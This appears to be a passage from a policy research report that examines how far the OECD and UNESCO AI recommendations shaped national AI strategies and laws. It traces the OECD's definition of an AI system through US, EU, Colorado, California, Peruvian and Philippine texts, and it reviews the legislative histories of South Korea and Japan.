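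Chile was the first country to finish its assessment, in under a year, according to the website indicelatam.cl. UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm to do the work alongside a government ministry. UNESCO (2025) described some of the countries' results in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology. Chilean ministries had trouble coordinating on data, only 15% of South Africans had basic computer skills, and Indonesia spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development. An AI law would do little about the last two problems, so a government that took its assessment seriously might sensibly fund training and research before writing one.

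The number of countries involved has grown quickly. The Chilean account mentions about 50, and UNESCO's 2025 submission gives more than 70, which includes assessments still in progress. India released its report in February 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026). Kazakhstan began an assessment in May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

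Outside funders pay for many of these assessments. According to UNESCO, an American foundation has supported them in 15 countries and the Japanese government in 24, while a project partly or wholly funded by the European Commission covers 18. If no country appears twice, that makes 57 of the roughly 70 participating countries. Participation therefore depends partly on donors' budgets and does not necessarily mean that a government planned to legislate.

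Laws that followed the assessments are harder to find. UNESCO reports that in 2024 it helped 60 member states integrate the Recommendation's principles "into national legislation and policies". That figure counts countries that received help, whether or not they passed anything, and does not separate laws from policies. The government of Laos said only that its national AI strategy would draw on the assessment, according to AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy*. Cambodia was already working on a personal data law when its assessment came out, according to the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). If Cambodia enacts that law, it will have done so after the assessment, but the assessment will not have been the law's origin.

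At a seminar in February 2024, two years after UNESCO adopted the text, more than 80 representatives of national commissions, the bodies that link governments to UNESCO, heard five examples of good practice. iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes an advisory board in Austria, a workshop in Rwanda, guidelines for teachers and pupils in Bahrain, preparations for an assessment in the Philippines, and national strategies and policies in Colombia. None of the five was a statute, even though the organisers presumably picked strong cases. But the assessments had barely begun. An assessment takes about a year and a bill two or more, so the first resulting laws would appear in 2026 or later.

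The periodic reports that member states must submit to UNESCO could show how many governments sent its AI recommendation to their parliaments and what happened next, but a consolidated public summary of these reports is hard to find.

The American foundation funded assessments in four countries, then five, then six. If its timetable set the order, rather than the governments' own plans for legislation, researchers could estimate the assessments' effect by comparing countries that had been assessed with those still waiting. Fifteen countries are too few for a precise estimate, but this comparison would be fairer than one between countries that asked for help and countries that never did.

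### Why self-reports overstate influence

Officials have an incentive to report many policies, and the OECD and UNESCO assess their own texts. The OECD concluded that its Recommendation "continues to be fit for purpose overall". That may well be true, but no one involved had much reason to look for policies that the Recommendation had failed to change.

Matching policies to principles is a more serious problem. The OECD's ten principles and recommendations range from research funding to accountability, so nearly every AI policy fits at least one of them. The OECD argues that the "direct applicability" of the reported initiatives to its principles shows the commitment of adherents. But the 170 initiatives from jurisdictions that had not adhered would probably be just as applicable.

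Growth in the OECD database is also hard to interpret. It now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and some of the increase since 2024 comes from new contributors, who may have entered old policies. In May 2026 a national contact point added UNESCO's Recommendation to the database. Later that month a contact point added Cambodia's readiness report, so the database now lists a product of UNESCO's monitoring as a policy initiative.

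Governments that did nothing with a recommendation have less reason to answer a questionnaire about it. When only 17 respond, many of the others could have done nothing. The OECD noted that some adherents gave no example of publicising the principles at home.

Self-reports can miss influence too. If a parliamentary committee borrows a definition late in the legislative process, the ministry's contact point may never know. Some officials may also use OECD vocabulary without knowing where it came from. Still, these omissions seem less important than the tendency to credit the principles with every policy that resembles them. The most reliable self-reports name a document that cites the principles, because anyone can check the document.

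### What national strategies contain

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reading the national documents themselves. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for AI strategies from 205 countries and territories and found strategies for 95 countries. They coded the 74 documents they could obtain in English, including updated versions, for whether each contained a given goal, approach or principle, and kept the passage that supported each decision.

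| Element | Strategies that contain it (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Fewer than 30 strategies focus on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Most governments therefore endorsed ethical AI in their strategies without focusing on legislation. They could still have legislated later, but a strategy's endorsement of ethical AI is a poor predictor of legislation.

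Only six of the 74 strategies leave out ethics, but this need not reflect the influence of the OECD and UNESCO. Eight of the strategies date from 2017 and 2018, so at least two governments must have written about ethical AI before the OECD had a Recommendation. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that Canada, China and Finland, which all published strategies in 2017, set much of the language that later strategies used. Human rights would be a better marker of influence, since both recommendations emphasize them heavily and a strategy about economic growth could easily omit them. Less than a third of the strategies make human rights a goal. However, mentions of explainability, which appears in the OECD's list of principles, rose noticeably after 2020, as one would expect if drafters were reading the OECD text, although explainability was also a popular research subject by then.

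Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with those of three regional groups. The closest match was in Africa, where national strategies largely share the African Union's priorities. Faveri and Bhasin think governments with little AI expertise may have used the regional strategy as a blueprint. If so, a nonbinding text may have the most influence on governments with few people to write an alternative, and UNESCO's assessments reach many such governments.

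Singh and colleagues used a computer to identify topics in 60 sets of documents from 53 countries, the EU and six UN or UN-linked bodies, including UNESCO and the World Bank. Their method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats groups of words that tend to occur together as topics and estimates how strongly each topic features in each document. Because the results depend on settings that the researcher chooses, the team built thousands of models and merged similar topics until 18 remained.

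UN bodies' documents mostly don't share topics with national strategies, although some overlap would be expected if those bodies had shaped the strategies. Singh and colleagues conclude that top-down influence from international organisations is not apparent in the national plans. Only France clearly shared UNESCO's main topic. The World Bank was a partial exception, as its topic also featured in the plans of India, Egypt, Uganda and a few other countries. The EU was a much larger exception, sharing a topic with 30 countries. It had asked its member states in 2019 to draft AI policies, although Singh and colleagues describe the influence between the EU and its members as running both ways.

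This is weaker evidence against the influence of UNESCO's Recommendation than it may seem. Forty-nine countries had published a strategy by the end of 2020, nearly a year before UNESCO adopted the text, so many of the 53 could not have used it. The researchers also merged all of UNESCO's documents into one set, and the resulting topic was mainly about journalism and the media. A second topic, about fairness and inclusion, stood out only when they analysed the UN documents separately. A method based on word frequencies would also probably miss a few borrowed principles in a long strategy about research and skills.

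The study did not include the OECD, but its results make it seem unlikely that the OECD Recommendation gave adherents a common vocabulary for whole strategies. Of the 30 countries that shared the EU's topic, 23 had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023, so some of their common vocabulary could have come from the OECD. But among other adherents, the United States, Canada and Japan each had largely separate topics, and Chile, Colombia, Peru and Brazil shared one with Spain. The Recommendation may still have supplied particular definitions or principles.

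### How fast strategies spread

Another way to look for an effect is to check whether governments published strategies faster after a recommendation came out. Faveri and Bhasin report that 49 countries had a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. These counts give the yearly hazard, h, which is the chance that a country without a strategy publishes its first one in a given year. In 2021 and 2022, for example, the number of countries without a strategy fell from 156 to 137, so (1 − h)² = 137/156, and h is 6.3%. The table assumes that no country had a strategy before 2017.

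| Period | Countries without a strategy at the start | First strategies in the period | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 205 | 49 | 6.6% |
| 2021–2022 | 156 | 19 | 6.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 137 | 27 | 7.1% |

The hazard stays near 7% throughout, with no visible jump after either recommendation. A large and lasting effect should have been visible in the data. If UNESCO's recommendation had doubled the hazard from 2023, about 45 countries would have published their first strategy in 2023–2025, but only 27 did.

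A shorter effect could easily not show up in the table, because the OECD adopted its text in the middle of the first period and UNESCO adopted its own in the middle of the second. If the hazard had been about 5% until May 2019 and then risen to about 9% until the end of 2020, there would still have been 49 strategies by then, and the table would look the same.

Faveri and Bhasin give yearly figures only for the 74 documents they coded. Three of these date from 2017, five from 2018, 18 from 2019 and nine from 2020. The 2019 peak fits an OECD effect, but it fits the EU's request to its members at least as well. The OECD also adopted its text in late May, which left little time to write a strategy that year. The count was 11 in 2021, when UNESCO adopted its text, then five in 2022, six in 2023 and 12 in 2024. By 2024, governments had also had more than a year to react to ChatGPT.

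The flat hazard depends partly on which countries are included. The 205 include the Holy See, Niue and several breakaway territories, some of which may never want an AI strategy. If 55 of the countries would never publish one, the hazard for the remaining 150 was 9.4% in the first period, 9.9% in the second and 12.5% in the third. On that assumption, the hazard rose after UNESCO's text, although ChatGPT and imitation of other governments could explain the rise just as well.

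Small changes in the dates also affect the results. If five of the 2023 strategies had come out a few months earlier, in late 2022, the last two figures in the table would be 8.0% and 5.9%, and the hazard would appear to fall.

The totals are uncertain. Faveri and Bhasin give no source for the figures of 49 and 68, and the appendix to their paper names 93 countries with a strategy, while the text counts 95. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counts more than 80 countries by mid-2025, which is roughly consistent with 95 by the end of the year. Researchers also disagree about individual countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists Mexico and South Africa as still developing a strategy, whereas Faveri and Bhasin count both as having one.

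A worldwide hazard also hides a large difference between adherents and other countries. By January 2024, 89% of the OECD's adherents had a strategy. Even at the end of 2025, at most 54 of the other 159 countries (34%) had one, if the OECD and Faveri and Bhasin define a strategy similarly. But 24 of the 46 adherents belong to the EU, which had asked its members for AI policies, and most of the others are rich. It is impossible to tell how much of the gap adherence caused without knowing when each country adhered and published its strategy, as well as its income and region.

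### Counts of enacted laws

Adopting a strategy is also easier than passing a law, and laws are much rarer. Using records from the monitoring project Digital Policy Alert, Stanford HAI counted no AI-related laws passed in the G20 countries in 2016 and 11 in 2025. Over the decade, the United States passed 25 and South Korea 17, followed by France and Japan with ten each and Italy with nine. These are national laws, so the US figure excludes those passed by the states, which passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025 alone.

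Adherents to the OECD Recommendation passed about nine in ten of the G20's AI-related laws, but the count does not show that the Recommendation led to them because it doesn't record where a law came from. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes a search of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", followed by automated analysis and manual checks. A law that copies the OECD's definition could count the same as one that mentions machine learning once in a clause about research grants.

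The laws that Stanford HAI describes differ greatly, as four of them show. The US Take It Down Act criminalizes sharing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Italy's law complements the EU's AI Act. Japan's law promotes AI research and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, while South Korea's sets a general framework for industry and public trust. A researcher studying the OECD's influence would want to read all four, but would probably not expect to find much of it in the US law.

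The count also misses some binding rules. It includes one law for China, the same number as for Canada and India, although Chinese regulators issued mandatory rules for labelling AI-generated content in March 2025. The ranking omits the EU, whose AI Act has more legal consequences than most of the national laws combined. A large bill with many AI provisions counts the same as a narrow one. Stanford HAI changed its method in 2026 and now covers only the G20, so its new totals are not comparable with earlier ones.

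AI laws have multiplied quickly in the US states without much influence from international texts. The states passed fewer than ten AI-related laws in 2020 and at least 15 times as many in 2025. Both recommendations address national governments, and no US state has adhered to either. Some state legislators may have borrowed from the OECD, but public concern about chatbots and deepfakes and the lack of a comprehensive federal law more easily explain the growth.

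The G20 figures also provide little data for an event history analysis of AI laws. Of the 13 G20 countries that had adhered to the OECD Recommendation by 2023, 11 had passed at least one AI-related law by the end of 2025, as had three of the other six. With so few countries, a difference of this size could easily be chance. All 13 adhered in May 2019, so there is no variation in their adherence dates to analyze. A useful study would have to cover many more countries, especially late adherents, and separate laws that regulate AI from laws that merely mention it.

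## Wording carried from the recommendations into statutes

Reading AI laws closely sometimes reveals where their contents came from, which counting them does not. The OECD's definition of an AI system is the easiest text to trace, because legislatures in the United States, Peru and the EU have all enacted versions of it. UNESCO's wording is much harder to find, even in a law and a bill that a UNESCO publication presents as examples of its influence.

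### How a phrase reveals its source

A researcher can trace a clause by comparing dated versions of the law and the recommendation, looking for wording that two people would be unlikely to write independently. If the wording matches, the researcher searches for older texts that contain it, because both documents may have copied a third. If the OECD changed a phrase in 2023 and a later law has the old one, the drafter probably used the old version or something based on it. A committee report that names the source can then confirm which text the drafter used.

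Shared themes are much weaker evidence of borrowing than shared wording. As a made-up example, suppose 95% of drafters who worked from the OECD text would include transparency in their bill, and 80% of other drafters would too. A drafter who used the OECD text is then only about 1.2 times as likely to mention transparency as one who didn't. Finding transparency in a bill would raise a 50% estimate that its drafter used the OECD text to only about 54%.

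Text comparison is good at confirming that a recommendation influenced a statute, but poor at ruling it out. Suppose that a fifth of the drafters who used the recommendation would keep its phrase "real or virtual environments", and that one in a thousand other drafters would happen to write it. If the chance that a statute's drafters used the recommendation starts at 50%, finding the phrase raises it to 99.5%. Not finding the phrase lowers it only to about 44%, because most drafters who used the recommendation would have reworded it.

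*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook mainly for US lawmakers, traces nearly every current legal definition of AI to one of four sources: a 2018 US defence law, the OECD Recommendation, a 2019 US bill on automated decisions, and the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI. It also finds that drafters often reuse definitions whole, even in laws with very different aims.

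UNESCO's Recommendation is not among the four. Its description of AI may itself draw on the OECD's, since it refers to systems "designed to operate with varying degrees of autonomy", which differs by one word from the OECD's 2019 wording.

### The OECD's two definitions

The OECD changed almost every part of its definition in November 2023, which makes it fairly easy to see which version a legislature copied.

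| Part of the definition | May 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | Can "make" its outputs | "infers, from the input it receives" |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

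In explaining the changes, the OECD wrote that contrasting "real" with "virtual" had wrongly suggested that virtual environments are not real. It added "content" to clarify that the text covers generative AI, although it considers content a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. On that reading, the 2019 version already covered ChatGPT, so a country that still has the old wording may have lost little coverage. "Implicit" objectives are ones that nobody programmed directly, such as those a language model learns from human writing and feedback.

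The newer version of the definition is not clearly better law, and a legislature that copies it also adopts its problems. Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed it for Adams and colleagues, argues that regulators will struggle to say what an implicit objective is. She also thinks that "infers" describes some rule-based AI programs poorly, and that the definition as a whole covers ordinary weather forecasting.

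### The first copy in US federal law

The US Congress defined AI before the OECD did. The defence law of August 2018 lists five overlapping descriptions, one of which covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates AI work across federal agencies, defines AI differently. Its definition begins with a "machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", then continues with the OECD's three outputs and its real or virtual environments. Congress replaced the OECD's sentence on autonomy with three functions, including perceiving an environment and turning those perceptions into models. These also closely follow a description the OECD published in 2019.

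A member of Congress introduced the bill in March 2020, less than ten months after the OECD adopted its Recommendation. The bill became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger defence act. Congress's earlier definition, in the 2018 law, looks nothing like the OECD's. This makes it less likely that the OECD's wording was originally American, although the United States took part in the OECD's work.

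Presidents Biden and Trump used the 2020 act's definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, according to Adams and colleagues. But when Congress legislated on the government's own use of AI in 2022, it referred to the 2018 definition instead. As of March 2026, more than two years after the OECD revised its text, Congress had not updated the 2020 act.

### The 2023 revision and the EU AI Act

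The EU AI Act contains most of the OECD's revised definition, but much of that wording appeared in earlier EU drafts before the OECD adopted it on 8 November 2023. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act a month later, and the final text dates from 13 June 2024. The short interval between the OECD's adoption and the Act is therefore weak evidence of rapid uptake.

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered software that works "for a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase borrowed from the OECD's definition of almost two years earlier. But the proposal's list of outputs included "content", which the OECD added only in 2023. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed on a version in which an AI system "infers" how to achieve its objectives. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 had both "explicit or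 implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Of the OECD's main additions in November 2023, only adaptiveness was missing from all three EU definitions.

Publication dates do not prove who wrote a phrase first. OECD delegates may have circulated drafts of the revision for months, and members of the European Parliament could have seen them. Twenty-two of the OECD's 38 members also belong to the EU, so those governments were working on both texts and could have carried wording in either direction.

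The OECD's own account supports reverse influence more directly. While preparing the five-year report on the Recommendation, member countries decided to update the definition urgently, before the rest of the report was ready. The OECD said it wanted the definition to be technically accurate, especially about generative AI, and saw a good opportunity to align the text with rule-making elsewhere, "including in the European Union and Japan". It added that alignment would strengthen its position in international AI governance. The account attributes the decision to member countries as a group, so it does not establish which governments asked for the change first.

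Outside observers understood the timing the same way. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the proposal to the OECD's digital policy committee and notes that people expected the EU to use the resulting definition. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* says the OECD made the revision in anticipation of the Act. Because the OECD changed its definition partly so that the EU could adopt it, the seven months from revision to statute are a poor measure of how quickly a recommendation becomes law.

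Without the OECD's revision, the EU would probably have enacted something close to the Parliament's version of June 2023, which differs little from the final text. The OECD's 2019 definition may have mattered more, because it gave the Commission a starting point. The Act still uses that definition's phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had just dropped the phrase for fear that readers would think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. Adams and colleagues list the Act among the laws that used the 2019 version, but most of the Act's definition matches the revision.

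### Colorado and California

Neither recommendation is addressed to US states, but two of the best-known state definitions use the OECD's words. Colorado's AI law of May 2024 defines an AI system as any machine-based system that, "for any explicit or implicit objective", infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". It lists the same four outputs as the OECD, in a different order, but omits the OECD's references to autonomy and adaptiveness.

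Colorado's law plainly copies its reference to implicit objectives from the OECD's 2023 definition. The handbook's entry on Colorado compares the law with the 2019 definition instead, and so mistakenly presents the reference as something that distinguishes Colorado's text from its predecessors.

However, Colorado's drafters may have taken the wording from the EU AI Act instead of the OECD text. When the bill was introduced on 10 April 2024, the Act's agreed text was already available and had nearly identical wording. Like the Act, the Colorado law also regulates "high-risk" systems and their "deployers". Colorado dropped the part of the definition where the EU and OECD texts differ most, so its wording doesn't show which one the drafters used.

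California's general definition of AI comes from AB 2885, which the governor signed in September 2024. It covers "an engineered or machine-based system" that can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from its input how to generate outputs. The rest again follows the OECD's revision, but California left out the list of outputs and the reference to adaptiveness after deployment. The word "engineered" probably comes from a 2022 technical standard on AI terminology. Adams and colleagues point out that the standard uses "engineered system" where the OECD uses "machine-based". California later reused the definition in its law on frontier AI developers.

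### How long the copying took

The table shows how many complete months passed between the OECD's adoption of the wording and each law's enactment. It includes Peru, whose law also contains the 2019 definition. The last column uses the same starting date for every law.

| Law | Type | Version copied | Enacted | Months from that version | Months from May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act | National | 2019 | 1 January 2021 | 19 | 19 |
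| Peru, Law 31814 | National | 2019 | 4 July 2023 | 49 | 49 |
| Colorado AI law | **US state** | 2023 | 17 May 2024 | 6 | 59 |
| EU AI Act | Supranational | Mostly 2023 | 13 June 2024 | 7 | 60 |
| California, AB 2885 | **US state** | 2023 | 28 September 2024 | 10 | 64 |

The short lags all involve the revised wording, and they probably reflect the timing of the revision more than any growth in the OECD's influence. The OECD updated its definition after four and a half years, when the release of ChatGPT had legislators in many places writing AI bills that needed a definition. Colorado's bill took only 37 days from introduction to enactment, and its sponsors could quickly copy the OECD's paragraph.

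These five laws are also a biased sample, because each was included because it copied the definition. The table shows how quickly a country can copy the definition, but not how likely a country is to do so.

Readers can't tell from the matching words alone why drafters chose them, because the statute would look the same whatever the reason. One plausible reason is that companies ask for them. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended the OECD's definition to South Korea in February 2023, when the country was considering an AI bill. A drafter might equally copy the definition to save time or because a respected organisation wrote it.

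### Peru's Law 31814

For Peru, the evidence includes a legislative record as well as matching text. Law 31814, *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (Congreso de la República, 2023), defines an AI-based system in Spanish that follows the OECD's 2019 definition clause by clause. The system works toward human-defined objectives, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, influences "ambientes reales o virtuales" (real or virtual environments), and operates with different levels of autonomy. The only real change is that the law calls the system "electronic-mechanical" where the OECD calls it "machine-based".

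The definition entered Peru's bill after the floor debate had closed and just before the vote, when the responsible committee announced several changes to the text. According to the statement published by the Congreso de la República, the committee had checked information on definitions "aligned" with the OECD's terms and was adopting the definition of AI from the OECD Council's recommendation. This is close to proof of copying. The committee did not explain why alignment mattered, but Peru was seeking OECD membership at the time, which is one obvious possible motive.

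The committee also took a sentence that the OECD never meant as a definition. Law 31814 defines "artificial intelligence" as a general-purpose emerging technology with the potential to improve people's well-being, contribute to sustainable economic activity, raise productivity and help with global challenges. The OECD had used nearly the same sentence in its background notes to explain why AI deserved a recommendation. The sentence is no help in deciding whether a particular program counts as AI, and a drafter working from scratch would be unlikely to write it. The similarity is therefore excellent evidence of copying, even without the committee's statement.

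*Governing AI* (Gutiérrez, 2026), a UNESCO brief for lawmakers, gives a different account of Law 31814. Gutiérrez writes that national AI laws and bills "explicitly and implicitly reproduce" the principles in UNESCO's instruments, and offers the law as an example. He points to its principles on risk-based security standards, participation by many stakeholders, ethical development and privacy. UNESCO's Recommendation covers all of these themes, and two of them, privacy and wide participation, are closer to headings in UNESCO's list than to any of the OECD's five principles. Gutiérrez could be right about those two, but he cites no shared wording.

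The risk-based principle appears to have another source. According to the Congreso de la República statement, it came from a proposal by a member of Congress named Cueto and replaced an earlier principle on supervised security. Cueto may have found the idea in an international text, but by 2023 the EU's proposal was a better-known source for it than UNESCO's Recommendation.

Another of the law's six principles shows that shared wording can reveal more about a law's sources than a shared theme. The principle on internet governance promotes the development and application of principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape the evolution and use of the internet. This is almost word for word the working definition of internet governance that governments agreed at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005. Peru's AI law thus contains nonbinding text that is 14 years older than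 the OECD Recommendation and has nothing to do with AI.

### The Philippine bill HB 7913

Gutiérrez's other example is HB 7913, a bill that would have regulated AI in the Philippines. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation Act (HB 7913) including user/subject rights* dates its introduction in the House of Representatives to 2 May 2023 and records no later step. The brief lists the bill's six guiding principles, so readers can compare them with both recommendations.

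| OECD heading in 2019 | HB 7913 | Closest UNESCO heading |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Same | Sustainability |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Same | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Transparency and explainability | Same | Transparency and explainability |
| Robustness, security and safety | Same | Safety and security |
| Accountability | Same | Responsibility and accountability |
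| None | Trust | None |

The bill's headings almost certainly come from the OECD, perhaps through the G20 AI Principles, which use the same ones. All five OECD headings are in the bill, though in a different order, and only one of them is also a UNESCO heading. Drafters working from UNESCO's ten principles would have had to drop half of them, including privacy, human oversight and proportionality, and then rename most of the rest in exactly the OECD's words.

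This result shows that inferring influence from membership can be wrong. The Philippines belongs to UNESCO but had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation by the end of 2023, so a researcher who looked only at which governments had endorsed which text would have wrongly credited UNESCO.

The bill failed to pass before that Congress ended, but three representatives filed a successor in June 2025 and thanked two of the earlier sponsors. The Philippine House of Representatives' *An Act Establishing a Regulatory Framework* (2025) has the same six principles. It keeps the heading on human-centred values, which the OECD had renamed more than a year earlier. But the text under the headings borrows little from the OECD. The principle on growth refers to the Philippine Innovation Act, and the bill defines AI as the simulation of human intelligence in machines "programmed to think like humans". The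 sponsors do not mention the OECD in their explanatory note.

Much of the bill's more demanding language comes from neither recommendation. Its "AI Bill of Rights" closely follows a document of nearly the same name, also nonbinding, that the White House published in October 2022. Under the American text, developers should build systems with "consultation from diverse communities, stakeholders, and domain experts". The Philippine sponsors kept those words but changed "should" to "shall", which would turn the advice into an obligation.

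A second bill filed on the same day, the Philippine House of Representatives' *An Act Promoting the Development of Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names the OECD in the first sentence of its explanatory note. But the definition it attributes to the OECD, about machines that acquire and apply knowledge, is in neither version of the Recommendation. A search for the OECD's name would find this bill and miss the one that copied the OECD's headings. Neither bill had become law when the law firm Morrison Foerster described the House's work on a combined substitute for the pending AI bills in 2026, so the lag for HB 7913 and its successor cannot be measured yet.

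### Whether shared words bring shared duties

The laws that contain the OECD's definition use it for very different purposes, and their consequences come from their other provisions. The US act of 2020 uses it to organise the work of federal agencies. In Colorado it helps determine which companies must assess their systems for discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing, although as of March 2026 the state had postponed those duties. In the EU, companies that use AI in prohibited ways face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

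Copied principles have even less effect by themselves. Gutiérrez notes that a law consisting only of principles imposes no specific obligations and sets no penalty for ignoring the principles. Courts and regulators can use principles to interpret other rules, but those rules create the duties.

Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, compared the regulatory requirements in eleven sets of AI rules from seven jurisdictions. Working for the monitoring project Digital Policy Alert, they matched each requirement to the OECD principle it would put into practice. They found 74 kinds of requirement, which appeared 744 times in total. Only three kinds, or 4%, appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination, and disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in only one or two.

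Governments often use different legal tools to pursue the same principle. For the principle on human rights and fairness, some rely on data protection law and others on consumer protection law. Even when two governments both address discrimination, one may give people a right to contest an AI system's output while the other bans discriminatory systems. A company that complies with the first rule could still break the second.

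These figures are good evidence that agreement on principles has not produced uniform duties, but they do not show that the OECD had no effect. Fritz and Giardini decided which principle each requirement belonged to, so a match does not show where the requirement came from. The number of shared requirements also depends on how finely one divides them, and using 20 broad categories instead of 74 would have produced more overlap. The comparison dates from mid-2024, before most of the recent national AI laws.

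Peru enacted the OECD's wording well before it imposed detailed duties. Law 31814 gave the government 90 working days to issue detailed regulations, but the government did not issue them until 2025, in the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo N.° 115-2025-PCM* (2025). CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression in Argentina, considers the decree far more important than the law, which sets out only general principles. Under the decree, providers of high-risk systems must explain in simple terms how the systems work and what their limits are, and companies must keep records of how their systems operate, according to Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). The OECD also recommends transparency, but it has no high-risk category. The decree took effect in January 2026, about 80 months after the OECD adopted its Recommendation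 and 30 months after Peru enacted the OECD's definition.

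## How six countries came to legislate, or did not

Shared wording can show where a clause came from, but not why a parliament passed the law containing it. Bills, ministers' statements and committee records are better evidence of the reasons. By the end of 2025, South Korea, Japan and Vietnam had passed AI laws. In Brazil and Chile, one chamber had approved a bill, and Canada's bill had lapsed.

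Four questions help separate influence from coincidence in these histories. Did the OECD or UNESCO text come before the country's own plans? Did the drafters cite it? Does the law contain wording that points to it? Would the country probably have acted anyway?

### South Korea

A member of South Korea's National Assembly tabled the country's first AI bill in July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That was about 14 months after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, but before UNESCO adopted its own and before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. South Korea's national strategy had also drawn on the OECD principles, so the OECD text came before the domestic plan to legislate.

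The bill then stalled for years. Some critics felt it put industry ahead of the public, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*. Legislators had at first favoured a "permit first, regulate later" approach, as IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports, and concerns about generative AI followed. The Assembly adjourned on 29 May 2024 without passing a law, and the pending bills lapsed, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*.

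Members of the next Assembly filed new bills within months, and a committee merged 19 of them. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The merged bill passed on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions (Bloomingbit, *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly*). President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law earlier that month, and the Assembly had impeached him. The bill still had overwhelming support from both sides, as Choi points out in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* (2025).

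The bill's breadth probably helped it pass. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) lists a national AI commission, a safety institute, and support for research, training data and data centres, alongside rules for "high-impact" and generative AI. Legislators who cared only about industry could vote for it, as could those who cared only about deepfakes. Deepfakes were a sensitive subject, since 53% of the people shown in deepfake pornography are South Korean, according to a security company cited by the International Bar Association.

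The act's wording suggests that the OECD had a modest influence. Most of the bills defined AI as the electronic implementation of human learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and language understanding. Civil society groups objected that this would cover old translation software, and asked for a definition compatible with the OECD's. The act kept the broad definition but also defines an "AI system" as a system that, with varying autonomy and adaptability, infers outputs affecting real and virtual environments. The word "real" comes from the OECD's 2019 definition, while inference and adaptability appear in the 2023 revision and the EU AI Act, so the drafters seem to have combined texts.

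The enforceable provisions draw less on either recommendation. Operators of high-impact AI must explain their systems, and companies must label AI-generated content. Safety duties also apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The EU AI Act contains this kind of threshold, but neither recommendation does. 김 and 오마르 (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, argue that the threshold and the labelling rules create paperwork instead of real accountability. The act took effect in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year on fines.

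South Korea would very probably have passed an AI law without the OECD. Members of both parties wanted one, the government wanted to support its AI industry, and commentators compared the result with the EU's act. The 67 months between the Recommendation and the act mostly reflect how long it took the Assembly to agree.

### Japan

Japan passed its law on 28 May 2025, 72 months after the OECD adopted its Recommendation and 42 months after UNESCO did. The parliamentary stage was short. Gutiérrez cites an English translation of the bill dated 3 March 2025, less than three months before enactment.

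The OECD adopted its AI principles well before Japan's bill, but a Japanese government council had already adopted a set of "human-centric" AI principles in March 2019, two months before the OECD. Japanese officials could therefore bring a developed national position to the OECD's final negotiations, and the OECD later revised its definition partly to align with rule-making in Japan. If Japan's act resembles the OECD's text, some of the resemblance may reflect Japan's influence on the OECD.

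Most of the act is about what the government should do. Gutiérrez lists articles on research, shared infrastructure, training and public education. Three of the OECD's five recommendations to governments cover the same ground, so on paper Japan has enacted much of that half of the OECD text. But the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing, as it was for national strategies. The act also directs the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms, without naming the OECD or UNESCO. Such a clause lets officials use new soft law without returning to parliament, but it places no duty on companies that a court could enforce.

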